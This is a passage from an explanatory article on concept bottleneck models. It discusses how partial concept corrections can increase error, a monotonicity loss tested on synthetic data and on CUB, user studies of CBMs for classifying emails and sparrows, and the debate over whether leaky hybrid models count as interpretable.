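A partial correction can do harm even without leakage. Suppose a model has concept scores for all three coins and predicts their majority. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, but the encoder reports 0, 1 and 0. The two mistakes cancel out, so the prediction is still right. Correcting only the first coin gives 1, 1 and 0, and the prediction becomes wrong. Correcting the second coin as well makes it right again.

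To discourage such harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonicity loss. During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct and then correct one more. The penalty is

max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

so it applies only if the extra correction makes the prediction worse. This penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor, but it can't directly change how the encoder scores concepts. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by making its concept scores less accurate.

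They first tested the two losses on synthetic data with five recorded concepts, few enough to check all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of orders passed through a harmful state. The full-correction loss made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but partial corrections could still do harm. Adding the monotonicity loss cut the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

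An experiment on CUB used hybrid CBMs trained with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and tested 512 random orders of correction. Without the full-correction loss or the monotonicity loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, correcting all 50 lowered the label loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonicity loss reduced this to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78% in all three cases. Concept scores became somewhat less accurate with the full-correction loss, and the monotonicity loss reversed only part of this decline.

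Most of the harm behind the 91.2% figure was probably tiny. Verghese and colleagues count an order as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point before the last correction. With the full-correction loss, the largest rise for each model averaged 0.0054. That is like lowering the probability of the right species from 70.0% to 69.6%. With both losses, the largest rise averaged 0.0004.

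These averages, each over 2,374 test images, can also hide serious harm to individual predictions. A correction could ruin a few predictions while slightly improving the rest. Every model in the experiment had a side channel, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from leakage and how much from mistakes that had been cancelling each other out. Verghese and colleagues also acknowledge that the random orders may differ from the choices a person would make.

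### What happens when people use a CBM?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested CBMs with 705 people in two online studies. Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in the first study and told two species of sparrow apart in the second. Each person classified ten items, and the model classified eight of them correctly.

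The participants were randomly divided into four groups. One group had no help, one saw the model's predicted label, and one also saw whether the model had detected each of six concepts. The last group could change those concepts and see the new prediction. These are the groups' accuracies:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
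| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts helped compared with having no support, but neither group that saw them was significantly more accurate overall than the label-only group. Bogani and colleagues still conclude, from two narrower comparisons, that CBMs can improve on a model that gives only a label under certain conditions. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were 68% accurate, versus 55% for the label-only group. In the sparrow study, people who changed at least one concept were 86% accurate, versus 79% for the label-only group.

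Both differences are barely statistically significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.049). The sparrow comparison also leaves out the 35% of people who could change concepts but never did, and those who did may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails. They had already excluded 38% of the people recruited for the sparrow study for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab.

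The studies support the view that people correct only some concepts. Each person saw 60 concept values and changed, on average, about 7 in the email study and 10 in the sparrow study. In the email study, people changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. Real corrections are therefore incomplete and sometimes wrong, whereas Verghese and colleagues tested only corrections taken from the dataset's annotations.

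Neither study shows whether leakage helps or harms users. Bogani and colleagues trained the two halves of each model independently and didn't compare leaky models with less leaky ones.

### What should an explanation provide?

Experiments can show whether corrections improve a particular leaky model, whether they still work on unfamiliar images, and whether people make better decisions with the model, but they can't determine how much of a prediction an explanation has to cover.

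Espinosa Zarlenga argues that many claims about leakage and interpretability are unfalsifiable because researchers have no agreed, measurable definition of interpretability. But the definition that Parisini and colleagues use can be tested. Someone who knows the 22 concept scores and the weights can work out the independent CBM's prediction, but for the hybrid model they would also need the values of 500 unnamed units. The hybrid model fails this definition, however well it responds to corrections. The disagreement is over whether this definition is the right standard.

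Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse the prediction with the true label. If an independent CBM mistakes a raven for a crow because it has no concept for size, its concept scores fully explain why it predicted "crow", even though they don't contain enough information to identify the raven.

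A stronger argument is that partial explanations are still useful. Experts often explain their own decisions only in part, and a birdwatcher may prefer an app that is right more often even if it can't give every reason. A clinician choosing a cancer treatment may need a fuller explanation. Knowing that tumour grade affected the recommendation helps somewhat, but if the recommendation also depends on a hidden estimate of whether the cancer has spread, the clinician can't check that estimate.

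It also matters whether users can tell that an explanation is partial. If the extra information is in a side channel, the interface can show how much of the prediction came from unnamed units. If it is hidden in the score for tumour grade, the clinician sees only a number that appears to describe the tumour.
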